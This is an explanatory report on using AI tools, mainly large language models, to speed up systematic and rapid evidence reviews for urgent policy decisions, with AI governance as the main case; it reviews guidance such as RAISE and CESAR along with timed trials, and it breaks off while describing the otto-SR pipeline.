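# Using AI to speed up evidence synthesis for urgent policy decisions, with AI governance as the main case

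## What evidence synthesis is and why urgent decisions outrun it

Evidence synthesis means finding the existing studies on a stated question, judging how far each can be trusted, and working out what they show together. Its best-known form is the systematic review, in which reviewers follow a written protocol and try to find and assess every relevant study. The methods come mostly from medicine, where Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes health care reviews, sets many of the standards. A systematic review often takes more than a year. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to speed up the work with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can read and write in response to instructions.

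A single study rarely settles a policy question. Chance may have shaped its result, or its participants may differ from the people the policy would affect. The first placebo-controlled trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir against COVID-19 had 236 patients (McDonald, Turner and colleagues, 2022, *Most published systematic reviews of remdesivir for COVID-19 were redundant*). Less than six months later, the World Health Organization's Solidarity trial reported on 5,475. Further studies help even when they agree with the first, because they can make the estimate more precise and show that an effect holds more widely (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024, *Updating a review*). Someone with a favoured answer can also often find one paper that supports it, so reviewers fix their selection rules before they look at results.

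### The stages of a review

Reviewers begin with the question, which in medicine they usually split into population, intervention, comparator and outcome. The same split works for other questions, such as whether labelling AI-written political messages makes them less persuasive. The population is the readers, the intervention is the label, the comparator is the same message without it, and the outcome is a change in opinion. The reviewers derive their inclusion criteria from these parts and write them into a protocol, together with the methods for every later stage. They make the protocol public so that readers can check whether the criteria or methods changed during the review.

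To find studies, a librarian or other information specialist turns the question into search terms and runs them in several bibliographic databases. The team may also search grey literature, which includes reports, preprints, government papers and company documents published outside journals. A study that the search misses never reaches the later stages. *Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance for rapid reviews* (Garritty, Hamel and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends checking the search terms even when time is short.

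Most of what a search returns is irrelevant. In screening, reviewers decide which records meet the inclusion criteria, first from titles and abstracts and then from the full text of those that remain. *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (Borah, Brown and colleagues, 2017) examined 195 publications of medical reviews, whose searches had returned between 27 and 92,020 records. The reviewers included a mean of 2.94% of the records and a median of 0.93%.

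The next step is data extraction, in which the reviewers copy the facts and numbers the synthesis needs, such as the number of participants and the size of the effect, into the same form for every included study. They also appraise each study, judging how far its methods support its conclusions. They use a standard form to rate its risk of bias, which is the chance that its design or conduct pushed the result in one direction. For instance, a trial that lost half its participants before the final measurement would get a worse rating than one that kept nearly all of them.

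If the studies measured similar things, reviewers can combine the numbers in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. In the simplest version, a study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance may have moved the result. Suppose one study found an effect of 4 points with a standard error of 1, and another found 10 points with a standard error of 2. The weights are 1 and 0.25, so the combined effect is (1 × 4 + 0.25 × 10) / 1.25 = 5.2 points. This calculation assumes that both studies measured the same underlying effect. If that is implausible, reviewers use a model that lets the effect vary between studies, or they describe the results in words. They then report the answer, how certain they are of it, and each step they took, in enough detail for another team to repeat the work.

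### Systematic, rapid and living reviews

A rapid review is a synthesis in which the team drops or shortens some of these steps to meet a deadline. Garritty and colleagues distinguish it from a systematic review done faster. A team that completed every step to the full standard in two weeks would still have done a systematic review. Cochrane's rapid reviews should take no longer than six months. The table compares the shortcuts that Garritty and colleagues recommend with ordinary systematic review practice.

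| Stage | Systematic review | Rapid review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | As broad as the subject requires | Few interventions, and at most seven outcomes |
| Search | Every source likely to hold relevant studies | At least two databases, with little grey literature |
| Screening | Two people judge every record independently | Two people judge about 20% of records; one carries on alone if they agree well |
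| Data extraction | Two people extract the key data | One person extracts only the most important data; another checks the critical items |
| Appraisal | Two people rate each study | One person rates and another verifies |
| Combination | Meta-analysis where the data allow | A summary in every case; meta-analysis if resources permit |

Garritty and colleagues give the basis for each of these shortcuts, and for most it is expert opinion. They say the 20% in the screening row comes from their own experience. They also cite two studies in which one person screening titles and abstracts alone missed more relevant studies than two people did. Nussbaumer-Streit, Streit and Porritt (2026) note in *Leveraging artificial intelligence for evidence synthesis* that the people who commission rapid reviews accept this kind of loss in exchange for speed.

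Cochrane (2017) defines a living review as a systematic review that is continually updated with relevant new evidence. The team carries out all the stages and keeps repeating them after publication, for example with a new search every month. This takes considerable resources, and Cumpston and Flemyng think it most appropriate when decision makers care a great deal about the question and new studies are frequent and important enough to change the answer.

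### How long reviews take and how fast they age

People usually say a systematic review takes 67 weeks. That figure comes from Borah and colleagues, who used PROSPERO, a public register of planned reviews, to measure the time from each review's registered start to its publication. The mean was 67.3 weeks and the median 65.8, with a range from 6 to 186.

The true average is probably higher. The sample included only reviews published by July 2014, so it missed slow ones still in progress, and teams often do weeks of preparation before the start date they register. However, the 67 weeks are elapsed time, which includes journal delays and time the reviewers spent on other duties. Borah and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 37 reviews by specialists at a private company, where the median was 1,110 hours of work, or about 28 weeks for one person at 40 hours a week. The paper's mean durations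 for funded reviews (42 weeks) and the rest (26 weeks) are best not used, because two groups that together make up nearly the whole sample cannot both average so far below 67 weeks.

Other estimates are similar or longer. For reviews of animal experiments, *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* gives a median of 16.2 months (about 70 weeks) from start to publication. The reviewers had expected to finish in 6.8 months but took 11.5 to reach submission. *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing* cites a median of 2.4 years from a Cochrane protocol to the published review.

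Whether such a wait does harm depends on how fast the evidence changes. Cumpston and Flemyng cite an assessment of 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005, in which the median review went 5.5 years before it needed an update. Only 7% were out of date when published. A review that takes 67 weeks is still useful for questions of that kind.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, systematic reviews of remdesivir were often out of date when they were published or soon afterwards. McDonald and colleagues collected 45 reports of such reviews published up to May 2021 and checked whether each included the major trials whose results were public when it came out. Of the 45, 23 did not. Another 11 were current when published but went out of date after a median of 10 days. A review that missed the Solidarity trial left out roughly three quarters of all patients in the four main trials, and none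 of the first nine reviews published after Solidarity's results appeared was up to date.

These teams were fast by the usual standard. A second study by McDonald, Turner and colleagues (2023), *Are COVID-19 systematic reviews up to date and can we tell?*, found a median of 91 days from last search to publication for COVID-19 reviews, compared with 253 days for a sample of reviews on other subjects. The median for self-described rapid or living reviews was 92 days, though there were only 15 of them. For reviews first released as preprints, the median time from last search to preprint was 37 days, which suggests that journal handling accounted for a good part of the delay.

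Continual updating did better, with some qualifications. Australia's living COVID-19 treatment guidelines incorporated each of the four main remdesivir trials 9 to 27 days after it was published. McDonald and colleagues helped produce those guidelines, so they were comparing published reviews with their own work. They also report that the guidelines were not current by the same measure between June and September 2020, when one trial's results were available only from a press release. Living reviews can still be updated slowly. The Solidarity results made two living reviews of remdesivir out of date. One was not updated for more than 16 weeks, and the other still had not been updated in September 2021.

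### Why AI governance is a hard case

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company rules that steer how people build and use AI. Evidence in this field goes out of date roughly as fast as it did in the pandemic, but for a different reason. Remdesivir doesn't change, so later trials add to the evidence from earlier ones. But an AI developer may replace a model within months with one that behaves differently, so a test result for the old model may still be correct but no longer relevant to the decision.

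The literature on AI tools for evidence synthesis is an example of how much a careful review can fail to cover by the time it is published. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, Harasgama (2026) reviewed 222 studies, more than half of them from 2024, after a database search that closed in February 2025. A review that began on the day the search closed and took the average 67 weeks would have come out at the end of May 2026. By that month, a living map of the same field listed more than 1,000 studies, according to Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues. The two counts do not give a growth rate, because the map and the review follow different inclusion rules. The available AI models had also changed. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues proofread their article with Claude Opus 4.7, which did not exist when Harasgama's search closed.

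A second difficulty is that much of what a regulator would want to know about AI models is in grey literature, including preprints and the reports of government institutes. Garritty and colleagues advise rapid reviewers to limit their search of grey literature, but acknowledge that for some topics it matters more than the conventional databases. AI governance is one of those topics, so a team that limited its search in this way would miss much of the evidence it needed.

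Developers also produce much of this material themselves. A system card, for example, is a developer's report on the tests and risks of an AI model. The developer has access to the model that few outsiders can match, but it also has a commercial interest in the result and a say in which tests to publish. A reviewer therefore has to include such documents but read them skeptically.

### Machine learning in reviews before LLMs

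Systematic reviewers were using software that learns from examples before LLMs arrived, most often for screening. Reviewers judged a first batch of records, and a program learned from their decisions and moved the records most likely to be relevant to the top of the pile. As The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* explains, such tools set the reading order and leave the decision to the reviewer. Other programs learned a single task, such as recognising reports of randomised trials, from a large set of labelled examples. *A full systematic review was completed in 2 weeks using automation tools* (Clark, Glasziou and colleagues, 2020) describes a review done with tools from this period. It is only one case, reported by the team that did it, but it shows that a full review could be done quickly before LLMs.

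Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues observe that LLMs need no large training set for each task and no programming skills. A reviewer can write the inclusion criteria in ordinary sentences and start. One tool can also attempt every stage of a review, including the writing, which the older programs could not do. None of the 222 studies that Harasgama reviewed compared LLMs with the older programs, so that review does not show whether LLMs do the same work any better.

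### How to measure a screener's accuracy

Researchers test a screener, human or machine, by comparing its decisions with a reference standard, the answers they treat as correct. These are usually the decisions of human reviewers. Suppose a search returns 100 records, 10 of them relevant according to the reference standard, and the screener decides as follows.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
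| Screener keeps | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Screener rejects | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant studies that the screener keeps (9 of 10, or 90%). Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it rejects (81 of 90, also 90%). Precision is the share of the records it keeps that are relevant (9 of 18, or 50%).

Precision depends heavily on how rare the relevant studies are. If the same screener, still with 90% sensitivity and specificity, works through 1,000 records of which only 10 are relevant, it keeps 9 relevant records and 99 irrelevant ones. Its precision falls to about 8%. That share of relevant records is close to the median that Borah and colleagues found. The percentage of correct decisions is a poor guide for the same reason, since a screener that rejected all 1,000 records would be right 99% of the time and find no relevant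 studies.

A wrongly kept record takes someone a few minutes to discard at the full-text stage, while a wrongly rejected one usually goes unnoticed, so reviewers generally put sensitivity first. These figures also depend on how accurate the reference standard is. If a tool keeps a relevant study that the human reviewers overlooked, its correct decision is scored as an error.

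## Setting the deadline and the error the decision can bear

The required accuracy of a synthesis depends on the decision it will inform, so the team can settle it before looking at any AI tool. A team that starts with the tool is likely to accept whatever accuracy the tool has. The people who commissioned the work have to supply most of the information: when they need the evidence, what they would lose by waiting, how much harm a wrong decision would do and whether they could reverse the decision.

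The date on the request may not be the real deadline. If a parliamentary committee votes on the 30th but its members settle their positions a week earlier, evidence that arrives on the 28th is too late. Or an official may ask for an answer by Friday when nobody will act on it until next month. The team should ask what will happen on that date, and what will happen if the synthesis isn't ready by then.

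### Weighing delay against error

A faster but less reliable synthesis is worth it when

weeks saved × cost of each week's delay > added chance of a wrong decision × cost of a wrong decision

The harm from delay and the harm from a wrong decision can be measured in any unit, as long as it is the same one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each week of delay does 1 unit of harm, a wrong decision does 200, and the fast synthesis saves 20 weeks. A full systematic review would lead to a wrong decision 8% of the time, and the fast synthesis 15% of the time. The time saved avoids 20 × 1 = 20 units of harm, while the added errors cause (0.15 − 0.08) × 200 = 14, so the team should choose the fast synthesis. If the fast synthesis led to a wrong decision 20% of the time, the added errors would cause 0.12 × 200 = 24 units of harm, and the team should wait for the full review. The two options break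 even when the fast synthesis adds 10 percentage points (20 / 200) to the chance of a wrong decision, bringing it to 18%.

The sum is right only if every week of delay does the same harm, which isn't true when the vote has a fixed date. A full review that arrives after the vote can't inform it, so the alternative to a fast synthesis is no synthesis. If the members would choose wrongly 30% of the time without one, even the synthesis with a 20% chance of error would reduce the expected harm by (0.30 − 0.20) × 200 = 20, with no harm from delay to subtract.

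It also assumes that the full review is as reliable when it arrives as it would have been at the start. The remdesivir reviews show that this assumption can fail badly. If new AI models came out during the 20 weeks and raised the full review's error chance from 8% to 11%, the fast synthesis, at 20%, would add only 9 percentage points of error. The loss from that added error would be 18, less than the 20 gained from speed, so the fast synthesis would become the better choice.

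A regulator can err by restricting a safe AI system or by allowing a dangerous one, and a single figure for the loss from a wrong decision can hide a large difference between the two. Suppose a needless restriction causes a loss of 50 and a dangerous permission a loss of 350. The seven extra points of error in the first example would add 3.5 to the expected loss if they were all needless restrictions, but 24.5 if they were all dangerous permissions, in which case the team should wait. When the losses differ this much, it is better to estimate the chance of each mistake separately.

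### Reversible and provisional decisions

The cost of 200 applies to a decision that stands. If an agency could withdraw a mistaken rule after a few months at little expense, the cost might be 60, and the synthesis with a 20% error chance would add only 0.12 × 60 = 7.2 in expected cost. Some decisions can't be reversed. A regulator cannot recall copies of a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run the model) once a developer has published them. If wrongly allowing publication cost 1,000, even seven extra percentage points of error would add 70, far more than the cost of 20 weeks of delay.

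An agency can also decide provisionally, using the fast synthesis now and a full review later. It pays for both, but it can act early and still correct a mistake. This limits the harm from an error only if someone revisits the decision, so it helps to set a date on which the rule lapses unless the agency renews it.

An interim measure can also reduce the harm from waiting. If a voluntary pause by developers cut that harm to 0.5 a week, saving the 20 weeks would prevent a harm of 10, and the fast synthesis would no longer be worthwhile even at a 15% chance of error.

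### Why the error chances are hard to know

The commissioners can at least argue about the costs in this sum, which are matters of judgement. The chances of error are harder to settle. Researchers who test AI tools mostly count mistakes in the synthesis, which may or may not lead to a wrong decision. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which AI tools got between 0% and 29% of inclusion decisions wrong (median 10%) and between 4% and 31% of data extractions wrong (median 14%). Nobody can put either median into the rule, because a tool could get 14% of the data wrong without changing the answer, or get one number wrong and reverse the answer.

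The 8% for the full review is just as uncertain. Cochrane acknowledges that there is no consensus on how correct a synthesis should be, even when people do all the work. Gartlehner and colleagues cite research in which up to 50% of the data elements that people extracted contained errors. That is the top of a range, so it isn't comparable with the 14% median for AI. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk that one person screening alone wrongly excludes a relevant study at 13%.

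The rule is easier to use if the team first works out how much added error it can accept. In the example, the team only needs to judge whether speed adds more or less than 10 percentage points to the chance of error, not whether that chance is 14% or 16%. If the team estimates that speed adds 2 to 6 points, it can go ahead. If the estimate is 5 to 15 points, the rule doesn't give a clear answer, and the team would do better to add a check or make the decision easier to reverse than to keep refining the estimate.

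### Turning the result into requirements for each stage

The team can also treat the break-even figure as a total limit and divide it among the stages. If the limit is 10 percentage points, the team might allow 4 for missed studies, 3 for wrong numbers and 2 for overstated conclusions, and keep 1 in reserve. The chance that at least one of these errors reverses the decision can't be higher than the sum of the separate chances, so adding them won't understate the risk.

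For missed studies, the team has to guess how many studies could each reverse the decision if missed. Suppose there are two, and the screener's sensitivity is the chance that it keeps each one, independently of the other. The chance of missing at least one is then 1 − sensitivity². This is 24% at a sensitivity of 87%, roughly that of a single human screener, about 10% at 95%, and about 4% at 98%. The limit of 4 points therefore requires a sensitivity of 98%. If the field held 30 similar studies and no single one mattered much, a far lower sensitivity would be enough, provided that the results of the missed studies were not skewed in one direction.

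Nobody knows in advance which studies are decisive, which weakens this calculation. But experts on the subject can often name some, and the team can look for those directly.

Wrong numbers do the most harm when the result is close to the point where the decision would change. The two invented studies in the previous section, with effects of 4 and 10 points, gave a combined effect of 5.2. Recording the 10 as 1.0 would lower the result to 3.4, which would reverse the decision if the agency acts on anything above 5 but not if it acts on anything above 2. Gartlehner, in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, grades extraction errors in a similar way. A major error could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrects it. A moderate error may affect how people interpret the data but does not lead to a wrong conclusion, and an inconsequential difference most likely affects neither.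 A team can accept some moderate errors in background details but should allow almost no major ones.

Overstated conclusions are dangerous in nearly every case, because some readers will see only the summary. They are also the easiest errors to prevent. A short synthesis may have five or six main claims, and one person can check them all against their sources in an afternoon.

For the invented decision, the requirements might look like this.

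| Error | When it can change the decision | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missed study | Few studies exist, or one could outweigh the rest | Sensitivity of at least 98%, and a search for the studies that experts name |
| Irrelevant study kept | Rarely, since the main cost is reading time | Few enough that reviewers can discard them before the deadline |
| Wrong number | The result is close to the point where the decision changes | A person checks every number behind the main result |
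| Weak study rated as strong | That study carries much of the weight | A person rates the most influential studies |
| Overstated conclusion | Nearly always | A person compares every main claim with its source |

The team should write these limits into the protocol. *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) likewise advises reviewers to set their thresholds in advance and keep them in mind when reading a tool's published tests. Otherwise, a team that sees a tool has a sensitivity of 91% can easily decide that 90% was enough all along.

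### The RAISE recommendations

The main guidance on using AI in reviews is RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, a set of slides by Thomas and Hair, describes its history. People from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which publishes reviews on social policy) and the International Collaboration for Automation in Systematic Reviews began the work, and more than 30 authors from other organisations joined them. They ran an online survey with 164 responses and posted a first version in September 2024. After comments and webinars, they posted a second version in summer 2025, this time as three papers. By April 2026 they had updated it twice and submitted it to a journal. None of these steps tested whether reviewers who follow RAISE make fewer errors, so its authority rests on agreement among experienced people.

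The first paper makes recommendations for each role. Reviewers should remain responsible for the synthesis, report their use of AI openly, meet legal and ethical standards, and share what they learn. Organisations that produce reviews should set clear standards for AI in their policies, help staff follow them and monitor how staff use the tools. Developers should publish how they built and tested a tool, state where it works best and where it fails, disclose their interests and keep monitoring the tool after release. Methodologists, who study review methods, should evaluate tools impartially. *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning* counts 87 recommendations across five roles, 26 of them for developers. A review team cannot enforce those 26, but it can refuse to use a tool whose developer ignores them.

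The second paper covers how to build and evaluate tools, and the third how to choose and use them. The third contains what the authors call a responsible handover framework, a checklist that a team completes before it hands work to a tool. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, go through its five areas:

- whether the tool's purpose matches the task, with a suitable degree of human oversight
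- where the training and test data came from, and whether they resemble the review's subject
- whether anyone has validated the tool, and whether its performance meets the team's own threshold
- whether the team has the skills, money and support to use it
- whether the licence, data protection terms and documentation are acceptable

The team then decides whether to proceed, proceed with mitigations, or stop. Reasons to stop include performance claims that rest only on the developer's own studies, outputs that nobody can audit, and terms that let the company train models on uploaded material with no way to opt out. Such terms could immediately rule out a tool for a government team that works with confidential drafts.

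Flemyng reports that the current recommendation for every LLM-based tool is to "proceed with mitigations". Reviewers must either check the outputs themselves or validate the tool within their own review. Thomas and Hair divide these duties by task. For drafting text or translating a search from one database to another, a person checks the output. For screening, extraction and appraisal, the team has to show that the tool works on its own review, as discussed later under testing.

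### The joint position statement and the agencies

Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues wrote their statement for Cochrane, Campbell, JBI (an Australian body that works on evidence in health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. All four published it in their journals in 2025. It commits them to the aims of RAISE and applies to people who write reviews for them. The statement shows that four large organisations have adopted the guidance, but it is not an independent judgement of RAISE, because nine of its 13 authors also wrote RAISE.

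Under the statement, authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible or how certain the evidence is, but generally don't need to report help with spelling or grammar. They should give the tool's name, version, date of use and purpose, explain why they consider it adequate, and disclose its limitations and any interest they have in it. They should decide whether to use AI when they write the protocol, and record the decision there.

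Flemyng and colleagues also recommend something close to the rule above, though without numbers. They suggest that reviewers treat the use of AI as one more trade-off, alongside those they already make between resources, urgency and scope. They say reviewers should consider who will use the synthesis, how much risk of error in its findings is tolerable, and how they could reduce that risk.

Agencies that assess medicines give similar advice. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, receives evidence from drug companies and academic groups. In its 2024 statement, *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, NICE tells them to use AI only where it has demonstrable value, to keep a capable and informed person involved, and to declare and justify the use. They remain accountable for everything they submit. NICE adds in *How this position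 statement was developed* that using LLMs to extract data is less well established than using AI for searching and screening. Canada's Drug Agency drew on NICE's position for its own. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study from health economics, summarises the Canadian position as using AI judiciously, and only when it is appropriate and valuable.

### Whether the standards set a threshold

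A reviewer who has read all of these documents will know who is responsible and what to report, but not whether a sensitivity of 93% is acceptable. Flemyng says there is no agreement on what level of performance is "good enough", or on how confident reviewers should be that a tool reaches it.

The nearest thing to an official set of numbers comes from a Cochrane study called CESAR. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes how the study compares AI tools with ordinary human work on real Cochrane reviews and allows researchers to drop a tool partway through. Flemyng published the thresholds for dropping a tool in June 2026.

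| Measure | Drop the tool if the estimate is | Drop it if even the optimistic estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in screening | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Specificity in full-text screening | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Sensitivity in data extraction | Below 92% | Below 97% |
| Major errors in data extraction | Above 3% | Above 2% |

The optimistic estimate is the better end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. A tool that found 180 of 200 relevant studies would have a sensitivity of 90% and an interval reaching to about 93%, so the researchers would drop it. A tool that found 18 of 20 would also score 90%, but its interval would reach to about 97% and it would stay in. A small test can therefore leave a mediocre tool in place. (For major errors the better end is the lower one, although the published table labels the whole column as upper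 limits.)

The screening figures come from a June 2025 Cochrane survey open to anyone with an interest or experience in evidence synthesis and AI (Flemyng, 2025, *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*). Gartlehner explains that three quarters of respondents would expect a tool to exceed the lower boundary, and a quarter would expect it to exceed the higher one. The figures therefore measure what people who chose to respond would accept. Gartlehner's slides also give slightly different numbers for extraction (90%, 98% and, for the stricter limit on major errors, 2.5%), which is another sign that the values aren't settled.

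These thresholds may be far too loose for a particular decision. In the example with two decisive studies, a screener with a sensitivity of 80% would miss at least one of them 36% of the time. If the main result depended on ten extracted numbers, each with a 3% chance of a major error, the chance of at least one such error would be 26%. CESAR's researchers chose the thresholds to decide which tools deserve further testing, not to set a standard for reviews. A review team should derive its own thresholds from the decision and treat CESAR's as a minimum.

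### Whether the standards fit a deadline of days

The handover framework takes time. A team has to find and read validation studies, check licences and perhaps write to the developer for missing information. To validate a tool within the review, people must first do part of the work by hand so they can compare the results. Flemyng and colleagues acknowledge that this takes time, effort and skill at the start, and leave reviewers to decide whether the gain is worth it. It often won't be when the deadline is five days. NICE also expects organisations to discuss their plans with it beforehand.

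Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, writing for Cochrane's group on rapid reviews, tell review authors not to automate any step fully and to have a person verify every AI output. They particularly encourage using AI as a second reader when there is only one human reviewer. The tool might check the abstracts that the person excluded and flag any that look relevant, which can catch some of the studies that a lone screener misses. This makes a fast review safer but not faster, because it adds a task and removes none. Gartlehner and colleagues also make no exception for a review that has to be finished in a week.

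A team that expects urgent requests can do most of the slow work before one arrives. It can choose its tools, test them on past questions in the same field and settle the licences. Flemyng and colleagues accept that a team can base its justification for using a tool on a justified use of the same tool in another review of similar scope. When the request comes, the team still has to confirm that the model version is the one it tested, check the outputs that could change the decision and report what it did. If the model has changed since the test, the earlier result is weak evidence of how it performs now.

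These standards apply to a government team advising on AI policy only if it publishes with one of the four organisations or submits evidence to one of the agencies. Otherwise, the team could let a tool screen every record unsupervised, and the calculation might support that for a low-stakes, reversible decision. If it does so, it should tell the decision-makers that nobody checked the screening, and avoid calling the result a systematic review.

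## Choosing how much of the work to give to AI

Once a team knows how much error it can accept, it can decide how much of the work to give to AI. AI can assist a reviewer who still makes every decision, replace one of two independent reviewers, or run as a pipeline from the search results to the analysis, with people checking at the end. The team can also choose a different arrangement for each stage.

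There is little evidence on how much time any of these saves over a whole review. *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?* covers 56 studies, but they measured savings on specific parts of a review. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 10% and 14% median error rates above, reviewed 19 studies and found little support for the claim that AI saves time. In one timed comparison, people took 644 minutes to design a set of searches. ChatGPT took 5 minutes but missed 95% of the relevant studies, and the AI search engine Perplexity took 57 minutes and missed 82%.

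### AI as an assistant

A team with a deadline days away can start this way immediately, because a person checks each output as it appears. The reviewer also gets to know the studies, which helps when an official asks about them.

The most detailed timings come from the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation that works with government. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison that BIT ran with two UK government departments from January to March 2024. Two junior researchers with similar experience separately reviewed the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. Both received the same briefing, search terms, inclusion criteria and templates. One worked without AI. The other found papers with Elicit and Consensus, two AI search tools for academic work, screened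 and summarised them with the language model Claude 2, and used Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4 to help with the writing.

| Phase | Human only (hours) | AI-assisted (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for candidate papers | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting which to include | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing each paper | 34 | 15 |
| Synthesising the findings | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising the draft | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

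The AI-assisted review took 23% less time. Its first draft took 63.5 hours, compared with 99.5 without AI, but it then took longer to revise, which used up about a quarter of the 36 hours saved. The government readers thought the human draft was stronger. Reviewers found the AI-assisted text stilted and repetitive, and said it presented each paper's findings in isolation. They seem to have known which draft was which, and several were more suspicious of the AI-assisted one, so some of the extra revision may reflect closer scrutiny.

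Egan and colleagues judged the two final reviews similar in quality. Each listed six ways technology affects growth, four of which matched, and drew three conclusions, two of which matched. But only 4 studies appeared in both reviews, while 16 appeared only in the human review and 18 only in the AI-assisted one. The search tools ranked papers differently, and the researchers also had to judge for themselves which papers mattered most. Two reviews done without AI might have shared just as few studies, but the trial included only one, so it couldn't test this.

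The AI-assisted list also included more old studies. Eight of its 22 studies dated from 2000 to 2009, compared with one of the 20 in the human review. A bias towards older papers would be a serious fault in a review on AI governance, but a single comparison can't show that the tools caused the difference.

The trial's main weakness is its use of only one researcher on each side. Two people doing the same job with the same tools could easily differ by 27 hours. The models it used are also long out of date. Current ones can take in far more text at once and may write drafts that need less revision. The AI-assisted researcher spent four hours working out which tools to use, and an experienced team would save most of that time.

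A larger pilot for the UK Foreign Office was less encouraging. The Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy (K4DD) programme answers the office's research questions, usually within one or two months. In *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026) report that ten researchers tried AI tools on 19 K4DD products between October 2024 and April 2025. Fifteen were rapid reviews with six days of research each. The tools were a general chat tool, a research assistant that finds and summarises papers, and a program for systematic reviews.

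The researchers rated the tools "ideal" for 4 of the 19 products, "tolerable" for 1, "superficial" for 11 and "no use" for 3. They found them most useful at the start, to get to know a subject and clarify the question, and less useful for judging sources or writing. The tools worked poorly on complex, multi-part questions, which are typical of K4DD's work. An attempt to fit the systematic review program into an existing routine for summarising new mpox research failed. Avis and colleagues think it might have worked if they had designed the routine around the program from the start, which is difficult once a team is working to a deadline.

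Of the researchers' comments on speed, 44% were positive and 6% negative, with the rest mixed. Of their comments on quality, 22% were positive and 28% negative. These are impressions, and nobody timed the work against a human-only version.

The K4DD pilot's rules probably explain part of the difference from the BIT trial. K4DD didn't let its researchers upload documents or use AI to write review text. BIT's researcher did both, and saved the most time in analysis and synthesis, where those uses matter most. A government team with rules like K4DD's should expect to save less than 23%.

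Other evidence on AI assistants is weaker. A user quoted in the Department for Business and Trade's *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says its search tool gives "a solid evidence base within minutes". The tool produces a table of papers, which someone still has to read. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* describes a user study with only two participants, who picked the ten most relevant records from lists of 100. They took 44.2% less time when AI had already ranked the list, and found more of the relevant studies.

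### AI as one of two reviewers

If AI replaces one of the two people who normally screen each record, the other person still screens every record. If the team also keeps any record that either the person or the AI selects, sensitivity can't fall below what the person would have achieved alone. This holds only if the person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

*PARIS* (2026) cites a test on three reviews in which 18 LLMs cut one reviewer's workload by 33% to 93%. The result depended strongly on how the reviewers worded the inclusion criteria. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Literature Review Platforms at Task-Level Against Human-Led Baselines* compared ten commercial platforms with three human-led reviews. An initial evaluation showed time savings of 33% to 47% compared with two human reviewers, but the platforms' sensitivity in screening titles and abstracts ranged from 46% to 100%. A platform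 at the bottom of that range, used as the second reviewer, would mostly add irrelevant records.

Two people screening studies usually catch more relevant ones than a person and an AI tool. *Human, AI, or Both?* (2026) reports that AI-assisted screening was faster but less sensitive than screening by two people, so people had to recheck the excluded records, which used up some of the time saved.

Replacing a reviewer with AI also saves labour, but the team may not finish any sooner. In a made-up example, one person needs 50 hours to screen 3,000 abstracts. Two people who each screen all of them in parallel spend 100 hours between them and finish after 50. If AI replaces one of them, the other still needs 50 hours. To finish sooner, the team could keep both people and give each of them half the abstracts, while the AI screens all 3,000. They would then finish in 25 hours, plus the time to settle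 disagreements with the AI. If there are 300 disagreements and one person can settle each in two minutes, that adds five hours per person, for a total of 30 hours.

This arrangement suits a deadline of a few weeks, a search with thousands of results and criteria that leave little room for interpretation.

### A pipeline that people check at the end

A pipeline is most worth using when there are more records than people could read before the deadline. It also suits a review that the team will update repeatedly, because each update can reuse the setup.

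The crudest approach is to ask a chatbot for the answer. As a final test, BIT gave ChatGPT 4 a 350-word briefing and told it to go straight to the conclusions. Egan and colleagues found the output sensible but too general to act on. A proper pipeline carries out the stages one by one and records each, so that people can check the work.

The best-known example is otto-SR, which screens studies, extracts their data and rates their risk of bias. According to the UBC Wiki, it uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes how otto-SR's developers used it to reproduce and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 citations. At one citation a minute, one person would need more than 2,400 hours to read them all once.

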